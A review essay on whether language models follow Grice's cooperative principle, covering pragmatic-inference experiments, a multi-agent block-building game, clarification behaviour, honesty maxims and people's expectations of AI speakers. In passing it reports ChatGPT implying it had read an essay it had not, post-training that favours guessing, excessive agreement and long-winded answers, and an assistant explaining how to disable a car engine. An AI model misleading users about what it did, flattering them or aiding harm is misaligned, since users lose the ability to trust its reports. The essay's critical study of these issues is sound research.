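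Pan and Bergen, in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rate how certain a character named Paul was, and compared their ratings with people's. Some models responded to the same factors as people. But a Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which represents the speaker's beliefs explicitly, captured more of the variation in people's ratings. They suggest that human-like inferences of this kind may require explicit belief representations.

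The direct comparison gave the RSA model an advantage, because earlier researchers had fitted its three parameters to people's ratings in closely related experiments, while the language models had no such adjustment. The comparison also covered only "know" and "think". Still, it shows that GPT models can pick up some of what a speaker takes for granted, which is part of common ground.

Listeners need to adjust differently for a speaker's motives than for incompetence, because they can learn a lot from what a speaker chooses to leave out but little from what a speaker omits through lack of skill. In another study that Wu and Cai review, a speaker looks in a refrigerator and says that there are bananas and apples, but doesn't mention the pears. When people explained the omission, they attributed it to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often for a non-native speaker as for a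 native one.

Suppose a buyer hears that a used car's engine was serviced last year but nothing about the brakes, and that half of such cars have good brakes. The figures below are invented, and the last column follows from the others by Bayes' rule.

| Speaker | Chance of mentioning good brakes | Chance of mentioning bad brakes | Chance that the brakes are good if the speaker doesn't mention them |
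|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanic advising the buyer | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Someone who mentions things at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The seller | 90% | 10% | 10% |

A buyer who only trusted the seller less than the mechanic would move from 90% towards 50%, which is still too optimistic. The buyer has to stop assuming that the seller shares the buyer's purpose, but still assume that the seller has a purpose and chooses words to serve it. An experimenter could test whether a model does this by changing only who says the words. Bila and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because Lisa is careless and has nothing to gain from being misunderstood.

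*WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) comes closer to the problem by using detective stories, whose writers give the reader enough to solve the case but use emphasis and distraction to delay the solution. Zou and Xu asked models to pick out the important clues and name the people involved. In 31 of 37 usable runs on one story, models from several developers named the same wrong set of characters. One sentence in that story cast suspicion on somebody, and a sentence next to it suggested innocence. The models chose the first sentence as a clue 25 times and never chose the second.

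The models may have treated whatever the author emphasised as important, as they would with a cooperative speaker. But detective stories are meant to mislead people too, and Zou and Xu report no human results, although thousands of people have played the same stories as games. If most human players accuse the same innocent characters, the models' mistake would be evidence that they share a human assumption. The study also used only two stories and didn't vary whether the narrator had a reason to mislead.

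## How models behave as speakers and partners

A model could pass every interpretation test described so far and still be a poor speaker. Under the cooperative principle, a speaker has to work out what the listener needs, say that much and no more, and notice when the listener hasn't understood. One way to test whether models can do this is to give several of them a task they can finish only by sharing information with each other.

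### Three directors and a builder

In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had language models play every role in a text-only simulation of a puzzle that people had already attempted with real Lego blocks. The goal is to build a target structure of coloured blocks, three layers high, on a three-by-three board. Three directors each see one side of the target. A builder cannot see the target but is the only one who can place or remove blocks. Everyone can see the board. On each of 20 turns, the builder receives three instructions and either follows one or asks for clarification. Some games start with an empty board and others with part of the structure in place.

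To see how hard the puzzle is when no information is hidden, the researchers first gave a lone builder all three views. It finished more than 90% of the structure on average, adding 62.4 percentage points to the starting position with GPT-4.1-mini and 63.5 with GPT-5.4-mini. When they brought back the directors and let every model see all three views, the gain fell to 10.1 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 16.1 for GPT-5.4-mini, even though no model needed information from another. In the puzzle's standard setup, where each director sees only its own side, the best average gain in the main experiments was 8.7 points.

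VanderHoeven and colleagues attribute the first drop to noisy communication, but it may also have had another cause. At each step, an aid called the "Oracle" gave the lone builder three legal moves based on the real target. Picking from such a list is easier than turning a director's sentence into a move. The models were also small. A newer small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did no better than GPT-5.4-mini with full information, but that is weak evidence of how the largest current systems would do.

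### What the theorem proves

VanderHoeven and colleagues also offer a theorem that when partners share a goal but hold different information, an instruction is "fully actionable" if and only if it follows all four of Grice's maxims.

Let $D$ be the facts that a director can see about the target, $W$ the facts already true on the board, and $U$ everything that the instruction states. A fully actionable instruction meets two conditions. The first is that everything in $U$ is also in $D$, and at least one thing in $U$ is not yet in $W$. The second is that

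$$\frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup (D \setminus W)|} = 1$$

The numerator counts the true facts the director states. The denominator counts everything the director states plus everything the director still has to convey. Suppose that on the first turn, a director can see four blocks in the target, one of which is already on the board.

| What the director describes | First condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
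| One missing block, correctly | Met | 1/3 |
| One missing block and the block already there, both correctly | Met | 1/2 |
| One missing block correctly and one wrongly | Not met | 1/4 |
| All three missing blocks, correctly | Met | 1 |

The theorem follows almost entirely from its definitions. VanderHoeven and colleagues define quality as stating only what is in $D$ and relation as stating something that is not in $W$, which together make up the first condition. They define quantity as adding nothing from outside $D$ and leaving out nothing that is still missing, which is what a ratio of 1 requires. The proof therefore shows that two sets of definitions agree, and it does not depend on any facts about conversation.

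The definitions are also open to question. The builder can move only one block per turn, yet an instruction that correctly describes one block scores a third. Mentioning a block everyone can already see raises the score, although Grice tells speakers not to say more than they need to. Manner is not strictly necessary either, because an ambiguous instruction lowers the ratio only if one of its readings is false. An instruction with two true readings can therefore pass.

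The useful part is a testable prediction that accompanies the theorem. If an instruction is false or irrelevant, there is no right move for even the most capable builder to recover. If it is wordy, incomplete or ambiguous, a more capable builder may still work out what the director meant.

### What made moves fail

In the main experiments, some builders received advice on how to interpret messages. The literal prompt instructed the builder to take each message at face value. The pragmatic prompt gave it questions based on the maxims, such as which director had been most informative and whether anything was misleading. Some builders could also use a tool that estimated how far each instruction would advance the structure towards the target. The table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged over 40 games, with GPT-4.1-mini as the builder.

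| Advice to the builder | GPT-4.1-mini directors, with tool | GPT-4.1-mini directors, no tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, with tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Literal | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1-mini interprets directors of its own kind literally unless prompted otherwise, and that GPT-5.4-mini gives instructions clear enough for a literal listener. These figures only weakly support that. Pragmatic advice made a significant difference in only one column, and that result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05), which would not be surprising by chance among eight comparisons. The tool helped more consistently. It lets a builder check which move brings the target closer, so the builder has less need to work out what a director meant, although the researchers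 describe the tool as a mechanism for pragmatic reasoning.

The researchers then looked at each maxim. They use "flouting" for any breach, though Grice meant only open ones. The directors' breaches were mostly mistakes.

- *Quality.* GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each message gave the right colour, size and layer for a block. Moves succeeded more often when more of these were right.
- *Relation.* Some directors went on giving instructions after their own side was complete. Builders that followed them failed significantly more often.
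- *Quantity.* The researchers used message length as a stand-in. Long messages from an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, which once used 601 words in a single message, tended to go with more failed moves by GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5.4-mini coped with them. Across all the directors, though, longer messages to GPT-4.1-mini went with very slightly fewer failures.
- *Manner.* Some directors gave two instructions in one turn, and this made almost no difference.

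The ranking broadly fits the prediction, but the measures are rough. When GPT-5.4-mini judged a sample of the messages, it disagreed sharply with GPT-4.1-mini about layers. For one group of directors, GPT-4.1-mini counted the layer as right 90% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 49%. The researchers ran each judge twice and got stable results, but this doesn't show which judge was correct.

Comparing the two builders gives better evidence for the prediction. GPT-4.1-mini's moves fell in the lowest range of a six-point correctness scale 23% of the time, against 9% for GPT-5.4-mini. The share in the highest range hardly differed, at 24.7% and 25.8%. GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger listener, turned many failures into legal moves but few into fully correct ones.

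VanderHoeven and colleagues also tried to train better directors. They collected 6,201 pairs of messages, one that a builder had acted on and one that it had passed over, and trained open models to prefer the message the builder had acted on. One training method raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B gave the right size from 64% to 99%. But this method and one other often made the team do worse, so describing one's own wall accurately is evidently not enough to make a good partner. A third method produced gains, but they were fragile.

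### Finding the right clue

In the block game, a bad move can come from a poor instruction or a poor reading of it. Qiu and colleagues scored speaking and listening separately with the Wavelength game. The speaker sees two opposites, such as hot and cold, and a target number from 0 to 100, then gives a clue of a few words. The listener sees the opposites and the clue, then guesses the number. For a target of 70 on a scale where 100 is cold, one person gave the clue "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3.

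The researchers recruited 708 people and used 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each. Several people wrote clues for each target. The researchers kept the clue that worked best in a first round of guessing, then collected 40 guesses for it. Speakers are harder to score than listeners, as in reference games, but these guesses measure how good a clue is.

As listeners, the largest models came close to human accuracy. The average guesses of the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's, although each model's guesses varied less than those of a group of people. Adding an RSA listener to a model did not significantly improve accuracy.

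The larger models were also strong as speakers, but in this role RSA significantly improved their clues. Writing out their reasoning first could also help, though less than RSA. An RSA speaker would probably give a lower score to "refrigerator", which someone else suggested for the target of 70, because such an obvious clue for cold is likely to make a listener guess too high. If checking clues this way improves them, the model already had the information it needed to choose a better clue but didn't use it when it wrote the first one. Similarly, GPT-4 could identify the redundancy in David's remark about the restaurant when asked, but otherwise drew no inference from it.

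### Asking when the message is unclear

Speakers don't have to get everything right the first time, because listeners can ask questions. In a recording of people doing the block puzzle, one builder asked seven questions in under thirty seconds, including "Right here?" and "So this is green?", before removing one block. A block that looked yellow to one director turned out to look green to another. VanderHoeven and colleagues chose this excerpt to show people repairing a misunderstanding, so it may contain more questions than usual.

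The models could ask for clarification too, but doing so used up a turn. Turns spent asking were scored in the lowest range of the correctness scale, along with failed moves. Only 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's turns fell in that range, so it asked on fewer than one turn in ten, even though about three quarters of its turns fell short of the top range. Bila and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.1, which grew less certain about Literal Lisa's instructions but still didn't ask her anything.

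Building common ground includes knowing what the other person has understood. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) cite work by Shaikh and colleagues as evidence that models' fluent replies depend more on statistical patterns than on common ground. They also cite a 2026 study by Jones and colleagues in which pairs of people and pairs of models formed shared conventions, but human-model pairs did not.

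Models do ask for clarification when someone sets them up to. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, built a GPT-4 agent that fetches keys for locked doors to help a person reach a gem. They gave it 55 instructions, of which 20 were clear and the rest were incomplete, impossible, irrelevant or ambiguous. One version of the agent had to check each instruction against the four maxims. It filled in missing details itself, and for the other three problems it asked the person what to do and offered suitable options. For instance, if the person requested a green key that didn't exist, the agent was supposed to ask whether they wanted the yellow key or the red one.

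| | With the maxims | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 95.3% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy of the options offered | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| Average length of reply, in characters | 228 | 401 |

In one case the person asked for "the red keys" and two red doors stood in front of the gem. The agent with the maxims brought two keys, and the other agent brought one.

The study is small, and its first author rated the replies. The version with the maxims also had to name the problem and explain it before replying, which may explain some of the gain, as extra steps probably did for GPT-3.5-turbo in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study. The results show that GPT-4 could ask sensible questions and keep its replies short, but not how often it would ask unprompted, because both versions of the agent saw worked examples in which an agent asks for clarification.

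### Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT

Mitiaeva and Xiao looked for signs of cooperation in conversations that weren't staged to test it. They analysed 15,881 conversations between a person and ChatGPT and 10,784 between two people. They scored each message for moral language and for 32 markers of politeness. They also measured how closely each message resembled the one before it by averaging their similarity in vocabulary, emotional tone, the rate of function words such as "the" and "of", and the rate of words such as "please" and "perhaps".

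Between people, this resemblance fell at first and then levelled off, but with ChatGPT it kept falling. The researchers then asked which features of a message predicted that the next message would resemble it. A positive figure in the table means that the feature predicted more resemblance, after allowing for the other features.

| Feature | ChatGPT's messages | One partner's messages in human pairs |
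|---|---|---|
| Softening, such as hedges, apologies and thanks | −0.470 | +0.303 |
| Agency, such as offering the other person a choice | +0.416 | +0.204 |
| Structure, such as reasons and connecting words | −0.473 | −0.131 |
| How closely the previous messages matched | +0.084 | +0.009 |

Mitiaeva and Xiao infer that ChatGPT reproduces the outward signs of cooperation without the underlying mutual adaptation, and that softening, which helps people accommodate each other, can hinder accommodation when a machine uses it. Their figures don't establish this, because two messages can be very different and still belong to a cooperative exchange. Suppose a user's request contains 20 different words and a helpful reply contains 400. Even if the reply includes all 20, the two messages share only 5% of their combined vocabulary. Mitiaeva and Xiao report that controlling for length didn't change the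 direction of their results, but they didn't measure whether ChatGPT did what the user wanted.

The reversal for softening also has a more ordinary explanation. ChatGPT often apologises because it has made a mistake or is refusing a request, and the user then complains or tries something else. The user's next message will look different, but the apology may not be the cause. This situation would have come up less often in the human pairs, who were chatting about set topics with reading material to hand. The researchers compared speakers within each set of conversations to limit such problems, but they acknowledge that differences between the sets remain. They also studied only OpenAI's models. Their result about agency is worth following up because designers could test it in an experiment by varying whether the model offers the user a choice.

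### Prediction or post-training?

Next-word prediction alone could explain some of these habits. Articles and manuals make up much of what people write, and their writers can't ask readers for clarification. A model that continues such text will tend to explain at length without asking for any.

Post-training could have the same effect if it rewards the wrong things. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier evidence that training on instructions and human ratings pushes models to answer even when asking a question would serve the user better. For example, when Google was training its LaMDA model, raters often marked it down for replying "I don't know" to a question about its favourite island. The review also links long-winded answers and excessive agreement to post-training.

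An example with invented numbers shows how training could favour guessing over asking for clarification, even with sensible raters. Suppose a request has two readings, and the likelier one is right 60% of the time. Raters see one reply at a time and give 10 points for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one, and 4 for a clarifying question, since it hasn't yet helped the user. Guessing the likelier reading earns 6 points on average, so training favours guessing. If raters instead scored whole conversations and gave 9 points to one in which a question led to the right answer, training would favour asking.

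Confident style is harder to trace to either stage. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 75 by human experts and 75 by other people. The models' essays averaged 7.1 runs of three parallel phrases, against 3.7 in the experts' essays. They also had twice as much of what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, language that sounds cautious but doesn't specify what is uncertain or why. More informative hedges, such as "may" or a reference to evidence, were less common in the models' essays than in the experts' but more common than in the other people's.

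Bakhshi combines these counts into a score for how far rhetoric outruns evidence:

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\rho \times p}{g + 1}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, $p$ the amount of performed hesitancy and $g$ the amount of informative hedging. The models scored 0.017 on average and the experts 0.009. But $g$ averaged between 0.18 and 0.28 in all three groups, so the denominator varies little and the score is in practice a measure of rhetorical devices multiplied by performed hesitancy. Bakhshi didn't check whether evidence supported the claims in the essays. The models were also instructed to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may have added hedges of both kinds.

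The four models didn't differ significantly on the combined measures, and Bakhshi takes this to mean that the pattern belongs to language models in general. Even if it does, it could come from either prediction training or post-training, since all four models had been through both. Separating the causes would require giving the same tasks to a model before and after post-training. Mitiaeva and Xiao's comparison of GPT-3.5 with its successors can't do this, since the generations differ in much besides post-training. Some of these habits are easy to change without new training. A change of prompt cut the replies of Saad and colleagues' agent by more than 40%.

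### New maxims for machine speakers

Miehling and colleagues propose to judge conversations between people and models by Grice's four maxims, somewhat reworded, and two new ones, benevolence and transparency. Benevolent speakers avoid harm and don't go along with harmful requests. Transparent speakers are open about the limits of their knowledge, what they can and can't do, and which subjects they won't discuss.

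Benevolence is a sensible rule for a product, but it limits when a model should cooperate more than it describes what cooperation is. Two burglars who whisper clear and relevant directions to each other are following Grice's cooperative principle. A model that refuses to help with the burglary is right to do so, and in Grice's terms it is opting out.

If a test treats both as one quality, its scores are hard to interpret. Miehling and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they asked three models to label 1,000 conversations against the maxims, and labelled 50 by hand to check the models' labels. In one conversation, a user asks which wires to cut to interfere with a car engine, and the assistant explains. The reply was harmful but entirely on topic. Llama-3-70B marked it as off topic because it might be harmful.

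Transparency is closer to what Grice had in mind. His maxim of quality already covers admitting ignorance, as when someone who doesn't know which town a friend lives in says "somewhere in the South of France." People seldom need to mention their other limits, because these are common ground. A colleague doesn't have to explain that he can't open an attachment without a computer. Users often don't know what a model can open, remember or look up, so it has to tell them.

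If users could count on models to be transparent, they could also learn something from a model's silence. If a model accepted an essay for comment and mentioned no difficulty, they would have good reason to believe it had read the essay. Amanda Guinzburg could reasonably have concluded this about ChatGPT, but she would have been wrong. The maxim of transparency helps users only if models follow it reliably. Stock disclaimers are a poor substitute, and Miehling and colleagues note that phrases like "As an AI language model" can frustrate people who want a straight answer.

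### Honesty and the speaker's role

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that honesty in speech consists in following the cooperative principle. AI researchers often equate honesty with saying what one believes, which is only part of one of that principle's maxims. In an old story, persecutors in a boat meet St Athanasius on a river, fail to recognise him and ask where Athanasius is. He replies "Not far away" and rows on. He believes what he says but is being dishonest, because he withholds what they need to know.

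They also add their own maxim, Consideration. A speaker shouldn't state something if she has reason to think the listener, given what is at stake for him, wouldn't rely on her evidence. Suppose Norma has read a forecast and believes it won't rain. She can say so to someone who is wondering whether to take an umbrella. But if Bob is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, she should tell him how sure she is.

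The evidence includes what speakers know about themselves. Suze knows that she tends to see only the good in her friend's music, so she shouldn't simply call it great when he is deciding whether to show it to a producer. Likewise, a model whose training had made it too agreeable would need to add a warning to its praise for a manuscript if the writer was about to send it to a publisher.

What honesty requires also depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer in court can honestly keep quiet about facts that would hurt her client. A teacher who rejects evolution can honestly teach it, because her pupils want to know what the science supports, not what she thinks. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that AI systems have no such settled role. Anthropic describes Claude as something like a brilliant friend with professional knowledge, OpenAI envisions a tool that can act, and users treat chatbots as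 therapists, research assistants and romantic partners. A model might mistake a question from someone in distress for an academic one and give an answer that would be honest in a seminar but is dangerous for that person. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty training can't be relied on to make models safe until someone specifies the role.

They are right about such cases, but many requests don't depend on a role. Someone who asks when the last train leaves wants the correct time, whether from a friend, a clerk or a machine. When the purpose of a question is unclear, whoever is answering can ask about it, as a good friend or doctor would. A model that seldom asks will get some of these cases wrong even if its developers have defined its role carefully. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also hold that only something we can fittingly treat as a person can be honest or dishonest, which again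 raises Almotahari's question about respect. A reader who doubts that models qualify can still ask whether their statements are fit for users to rely on.

Researchers could test Consideration much as they test a listener's assumptions. They could ask a model whether it will rain, either for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella or for someone planning a dangerous hike, and give it a forecast for either the next hour or five days ahead. A cooperative speaker would express the most doubt to the hiker when the forecast is for five days ahead, and the least to the person deciding about an umbrella when it is for the next hour. If a model hedged equally in all four cases, neither person could use its hedges to decide what to do.

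## Whether people expect cooperation from a model

Even if a model hedges more when its evidence is weaker and the stakes are higher, the hiker benefits only if she takes the hedge as deliberate. If she thinks models hedge out of habit, she will ignore it. Cooperative inference therefore depends on what listeners assume about a speaker as well as on how the speaker behaves. Gvoždiak complains that research on models neglects the human partner, and only a few experiments have examined what people assume about models.

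Perceived ability, the belief that a speaker can choose words sensibly, is easy to confuse with expected cooperation, the belief that the speaker will do so for the listener's benefit. A colleague may be able to write clear emails but still write them hastily, without rereading them. A reader can infer something from his exact wording only by assuming that he took some care over it.

### Reading messages from ChatGPT

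In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) told 40 people that ChatGPT had chosen the messages in a reference game. The speaker could send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle". In the critical rounds, a message such as "red" fitted both a red square and a red circle but implied the square, as in the earlier game. Participants divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely they thought ChatGPT was to mean each one.

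On average, participants gave the intended object 60.4 points. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people gave it 70.8 points when they thought another adult had sent the message and 56.8 when they thought a four-year-old had. People evidently drew a weaker inference from ChatGPT's messages than from an adult's.

Yet they thought highly of ChatGPT's ability. After the game, the researchers showed them a round from the speaker's side and asked how ChatGPT would choose its message. Of the 40 people, 25 described a process of elimination that leads to the clearer message. The researchers then explained the reasoning and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it. The average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Most of the people who answered 5 had given the intended object few points in the game.

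Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may believe ChatGPT could pick the most helpful message without believing that it would. They also mention a simpler explanation, that some participants couldn't solve the game until they saw it from the speaker's side. They didn't ask whether participants expected ChatGPT to be helpful, so the "not cooperative" in the paper's title is an inference from the mismatch between two other measures.

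### What an average of 60 points means

The comparison figures come from Mayn, Loy and Demberg, in *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, published in 2025. They adapt the RSA model to a listener who isn't sure how careful the speaker is. The listener gives a probability $\lambda$ to a speaker who always picks the best message, and the rest to one who picks at random among the true messages. A speaker who means the square has to send "red". A speaker who means the circle sends "red" only when picking at random, and then only half the time. If both objects are equally likely beforehand, then

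$$P(\text{square}\mid\text{“red”}) = \frac{1}{1+(1-\lambda)/2} = \frac{2}{3-\lambda}$$

A listener gives from 67 points out of 100, if sure that the speaker picks at random, to 100, if sure that the speaker is careful. A literal listener gives 50.

The average for ChatGPT is too low for any value of $\lambda$ and too high for a literal listener, probably because it combines people who did different things. The researchers asked all participants to explain one of their answers, and many said they had guessed between the two objects that fitted.

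| Supposed speaker | Average points for the intended object | Guessed | Reasoned about the other messages | Average for those who didn't guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 16 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 85 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 20 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 71 |
| Four-year-old | 56.8 | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 66 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the others, and assumes that everyone who guessed gave 50 points. It shows how the average could mislead, since someone who reads that ChatGPT scored 60 might think all 40 people leaned slightly towards the square, when half of them didn't lean either way.

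The guesses are also weak evidence of what people expect from ChatGPT. Sixteen people guessed even when they thought an adult was speaking. They presumably believe adults can choose sensible words, so they probably missed the inference. If only 16 people had guessed in the ChatGPT group too, its average would have risen by about two points, so most of the ten-point gap comes from people who did not guess and were less confident with ChatGPT.

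It is hard to infer their beliefs from their points. According to the formula, 71 points means a $\lambda$ of about 0.18, and 85 points a $\lambda$ of about 0.65. But some participants in the study of adults and children explained that they put 25 points on the wrong object because they saw a 25% chance that the child had gone by colour alone. This is a mistake, because a child who chooses at random will still pick the best message half the time. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the square should get 89 points. If the ChatGPT group made the same mistake, their 71 points would mean that they thought ChatGPT 71% likely to choose carefully, rather than about 18%.

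A follow-up by Mayn, Duff and colleagues, *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, tested the lower end of the formula by telling participants that the speaker was a simple computer program that picked any true message at random. The RSA model predicts that participants will give the intended object 67 points. At least 65% of the 79 participants in the analysis gave it about 50, and in the first half of the experiment only one person gave it about 67.

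Some participants then practised ticking every message that was true of each object. They did this correctly 95% of the time, but the practice didn't change how they interpreted the messages. A few others treated the program as a sensible speaker, even though the instructions said it wasn't one.

The answer of 50 is defensible if participants assumed that the program was more likely to pick an object that it had more messages for. An object with two messages would then come up twice as often as one with a single message, but the program would send the shared message for it only half the time, so the shared message would be equally likely to refer to either object. The researchers doubt that most people made such a complicated assumption.

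The follow-up makes it harder to interpret the guesses about ChatGPT. Some people may have given 50 because they missed the inference. Others may have seen it but decided that ChatGPT couldn't be relied on to choose carefully, without working out that the square was still more likely. The follow-up also matters for anyone who uses the RSA model to score language models, because a language model that gave 67 points with a random speaker would match the theory but differ from nearly everybody.

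### Problems with the comparison

People in the ChatGPT study and the earlier study were recruited separately, so they may have differed in ways that have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The figure for the four-year-old is particularly doubtful. Participants read that the child had been pretending to send messages to an alien, and they may have doubted the alien. When the researchers dropped the alien and showed a photograph of a child instead, the average rose to 62.2, above ChatGPT's 60.4, so the study gives no good reason to think that people trust ChatGPT's wording more than a small child's. The figure for an adult hardly changed, from 70.8 to 70.7.

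In another version, the researchers only mentioned the child, without an alien or a photograph, and found no clear effect. People apparently need a vivid idea of the speaker before it changes how they interpret a message. Participants in the ChatGPT study may not have had one, since they rated their experience with ChatGPT at 2.08 out of 5 on average. The study also dates from 2024 and described ChatGPT 3.5, so people who now use a chatbot every day could easily have different expectations.

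There is little reason to worry that the two groups simply used the sliders differently. That explanation would be more plausible if adults had got higher ratings than ChatGPT "regardless of trial type", as the 2024 paper reports. But the paper's statistical model gives an average over two types of round, and its coefficients imply a difference of about 10.3 points when the message was ambiguous and only half a point when it fitted a single object.

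### When an AI seems to be joking

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, avoided the problem of borrowed comparison groups by including both kinds of speaker in one experiment. Their 59 Mandarin-speaking participants read short exchanges, such as one in which somebody says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and another replies "You ate so healthily!" Both groups read the same replies, but one believed they came from a person and the other believed they came from an AI companion.

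Each participant judged about 40 of these odd replies. Participants took roughly 70% of them as irony when the supposed author was a person, but only 55% when it was an AI. The share they attributed to a misunderstanding was about 15% for a person and 39% for an AI.

A reader who thinks that the AI misunderstood doubts its ability, but can still believe that it was trying to help. The doubt may also be reasonable, because if AI companions misunderstand people more often than friends do, a strange reply from an AI is more likely to be a mistake. The researchers introduced the AI as a system built in their own laboratory, so participants had no experience with it.

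Rao and colleagues also recorded brain activity. A late response that researchers associate with working out non-literal meaning was weaker for the AI's ironic remarks than for the person's, which they take as a sign that readers attributed less intention to the AI. But within the AI group, the response was also weaker in people who considered AI more trustworthy, which they attribute to less effort. Because they interpret a weak response in two different ways, the participants' own answers are better evidence.

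### Whose right-hand side?

When two people sit facing each other and one asks for "the stapler on the right", the listener has to decide whose right the speaker means. A listener who uses their own right may be assuming that the speaker has already adopted the listener's perspective. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, used this ambiguity to study what people expect of computers. Participants in their online experiments heard such requests from a partner across a virtual table.

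With left and right, 81% of listeners mostly used their own viewpoint when they thought their partner was human, and 89% did when they thought it was a computer, a borderline difference. With front and back, the figures were 8% and 31%, a much larger difference. In a third experiment, both partners were computers. With the one that seemed basic, 38% of listeners mostly used their own viewpoint. With the one that seemed modern, 56% did according to the published percentages, or 60% according to the published counts.

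In 2011, Duran and colleagues found the opposite, that listeners were more willing to take a computer's viewpoint than a person's. Loy and Demberg think that people used to make allowances for computers and now expect computers to make allowances for them. Listeners might also just make less effort for a machine, but that wouldn't explain why they made more effort for the basic computer than for the modern one. The evidence has weaknesses. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 175 of the 524 recruits because they suspected that the partner or the interaction wasn't genuine. The experiment also took place in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. And a system presented as basic can't show how people treat a language model, as Wu and Cai point out about a related kind of experiment.

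People expect a modern computer to adapt to their viewpoint, but they don't expect ChatGPT to choose its messages carefully. Mayn and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain this difference. Anybody can see that there are two viewpoints at a table, whereas many people miss the inference in the reference game. People may also assume that programmers built perspective-taking into the first system, while ChatGPT would have to work out the game for itself. If so, people judge a machine's cooperation task by task instead of having a single level of trust in it.

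Studies consistently find that people adapt their language for computer partners, according to *Talking to…uh…um…Machines* (2025). How much they adapt may depend on whether they see the machine as working with them. In a 2023 experiment by Peña and colleagues, described by Mayn and colleagues, people had to get a partner to pick objects from a grid. They were more likely to consider what the partner could see when the partner was human than when it was a computer. The difference disappeared when the researchers stressed that the computer was a collaborative agent with the same goal and was separate from the system running the experiment.

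This result is more direct evidence about expected cooperation than the others, because the new description gave the computer a shared goal and no extra skill. But the description also told participants that their partner was separate from the system running the experiment. Without being told this, a participant could reasonably think that the partner already knows everything in the grid, and so have no reason to consider what it can see.

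### An assistant that leaves things out

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether people can understand a machine that deliberately says less than it could. Their 114 participants each watched 24 changing numbers that described the state of four drones, and clicked on any number that reached a dangerous level. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Beforehand, participants read a briefing that told them about either most of the coming problems or only a few.

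A voice assistant helped them. For one group, it announced problems in full and in the order they arose, for example "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of time. For the other group, it used an RSA model of what the listener already knew. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the assistant might say only "battery low". Each shorter alert saved more than a second, which the assistant could use to announce problems the listener wasn't expecting.

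Participants found the right problem after 95.3% of the incomplete alerts and 97.9% of the full ones. Their first click after an incomplete alert was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 29% for someone going by the words alone. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after an incomplete alert ended, but because it ended sooner, they still clicked about half a second earlier overall.

| | Assistant that adapts to the listener | Assistant that names everything in full |
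|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected after a full briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems detected after a sparse briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Unbriefed problems that the assistant announced | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Scenes in which participants rated it helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

After adjusting for other factors, the odds of detecting a problem were 1.73 times as high with the adaptive assistant. The benefit was clear only when people had been given sparse briefings, although Das and colleagues had predicted that well-briefed people would benefit more.

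They acknowledge that their design can't show that the incomplete alerts caused the benefit, because the two assistants also differed in which problems they announced and when. The alert schedules in their supplement suggest that the choice of problems mattered more. In seven of the ten scenes with sparse briefings, the adaptive assistant gave only complete alerts. It did better there largely because it skipped problems people already knew about.

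The high success rate with incomplete alerts seems to conflict with the ChatGPT study, but the two tasks call for different inferences. In the reference game, both candidate objects are equally likely beforehand, so the listener has to reason about how the speaker chooses messages. In the drone task, the listener can rely mostly on prior expectations. Someone who hears "battery low" and remembers that drone 3's battery was due to fail can click on it without wondering why the assistant left out the drone's number. Participants clearly used their expectations, since they were more likely to click first on a problem they had expected before the scene began, even after allowing for the numbers on the screen. But they could have done this with an assistant that dropped words at random.

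The study also can't show whether people treat a machine differently from a person, because no group believed that a human was speaking. The assistant wasn't a language model either. It followed schedules that the researchers had fixed in advance, and its information about what each participant knew was accurate because the researchers had written the briefings. A language model would have to guess what its user knows and would sometimes leave out something the user needed.

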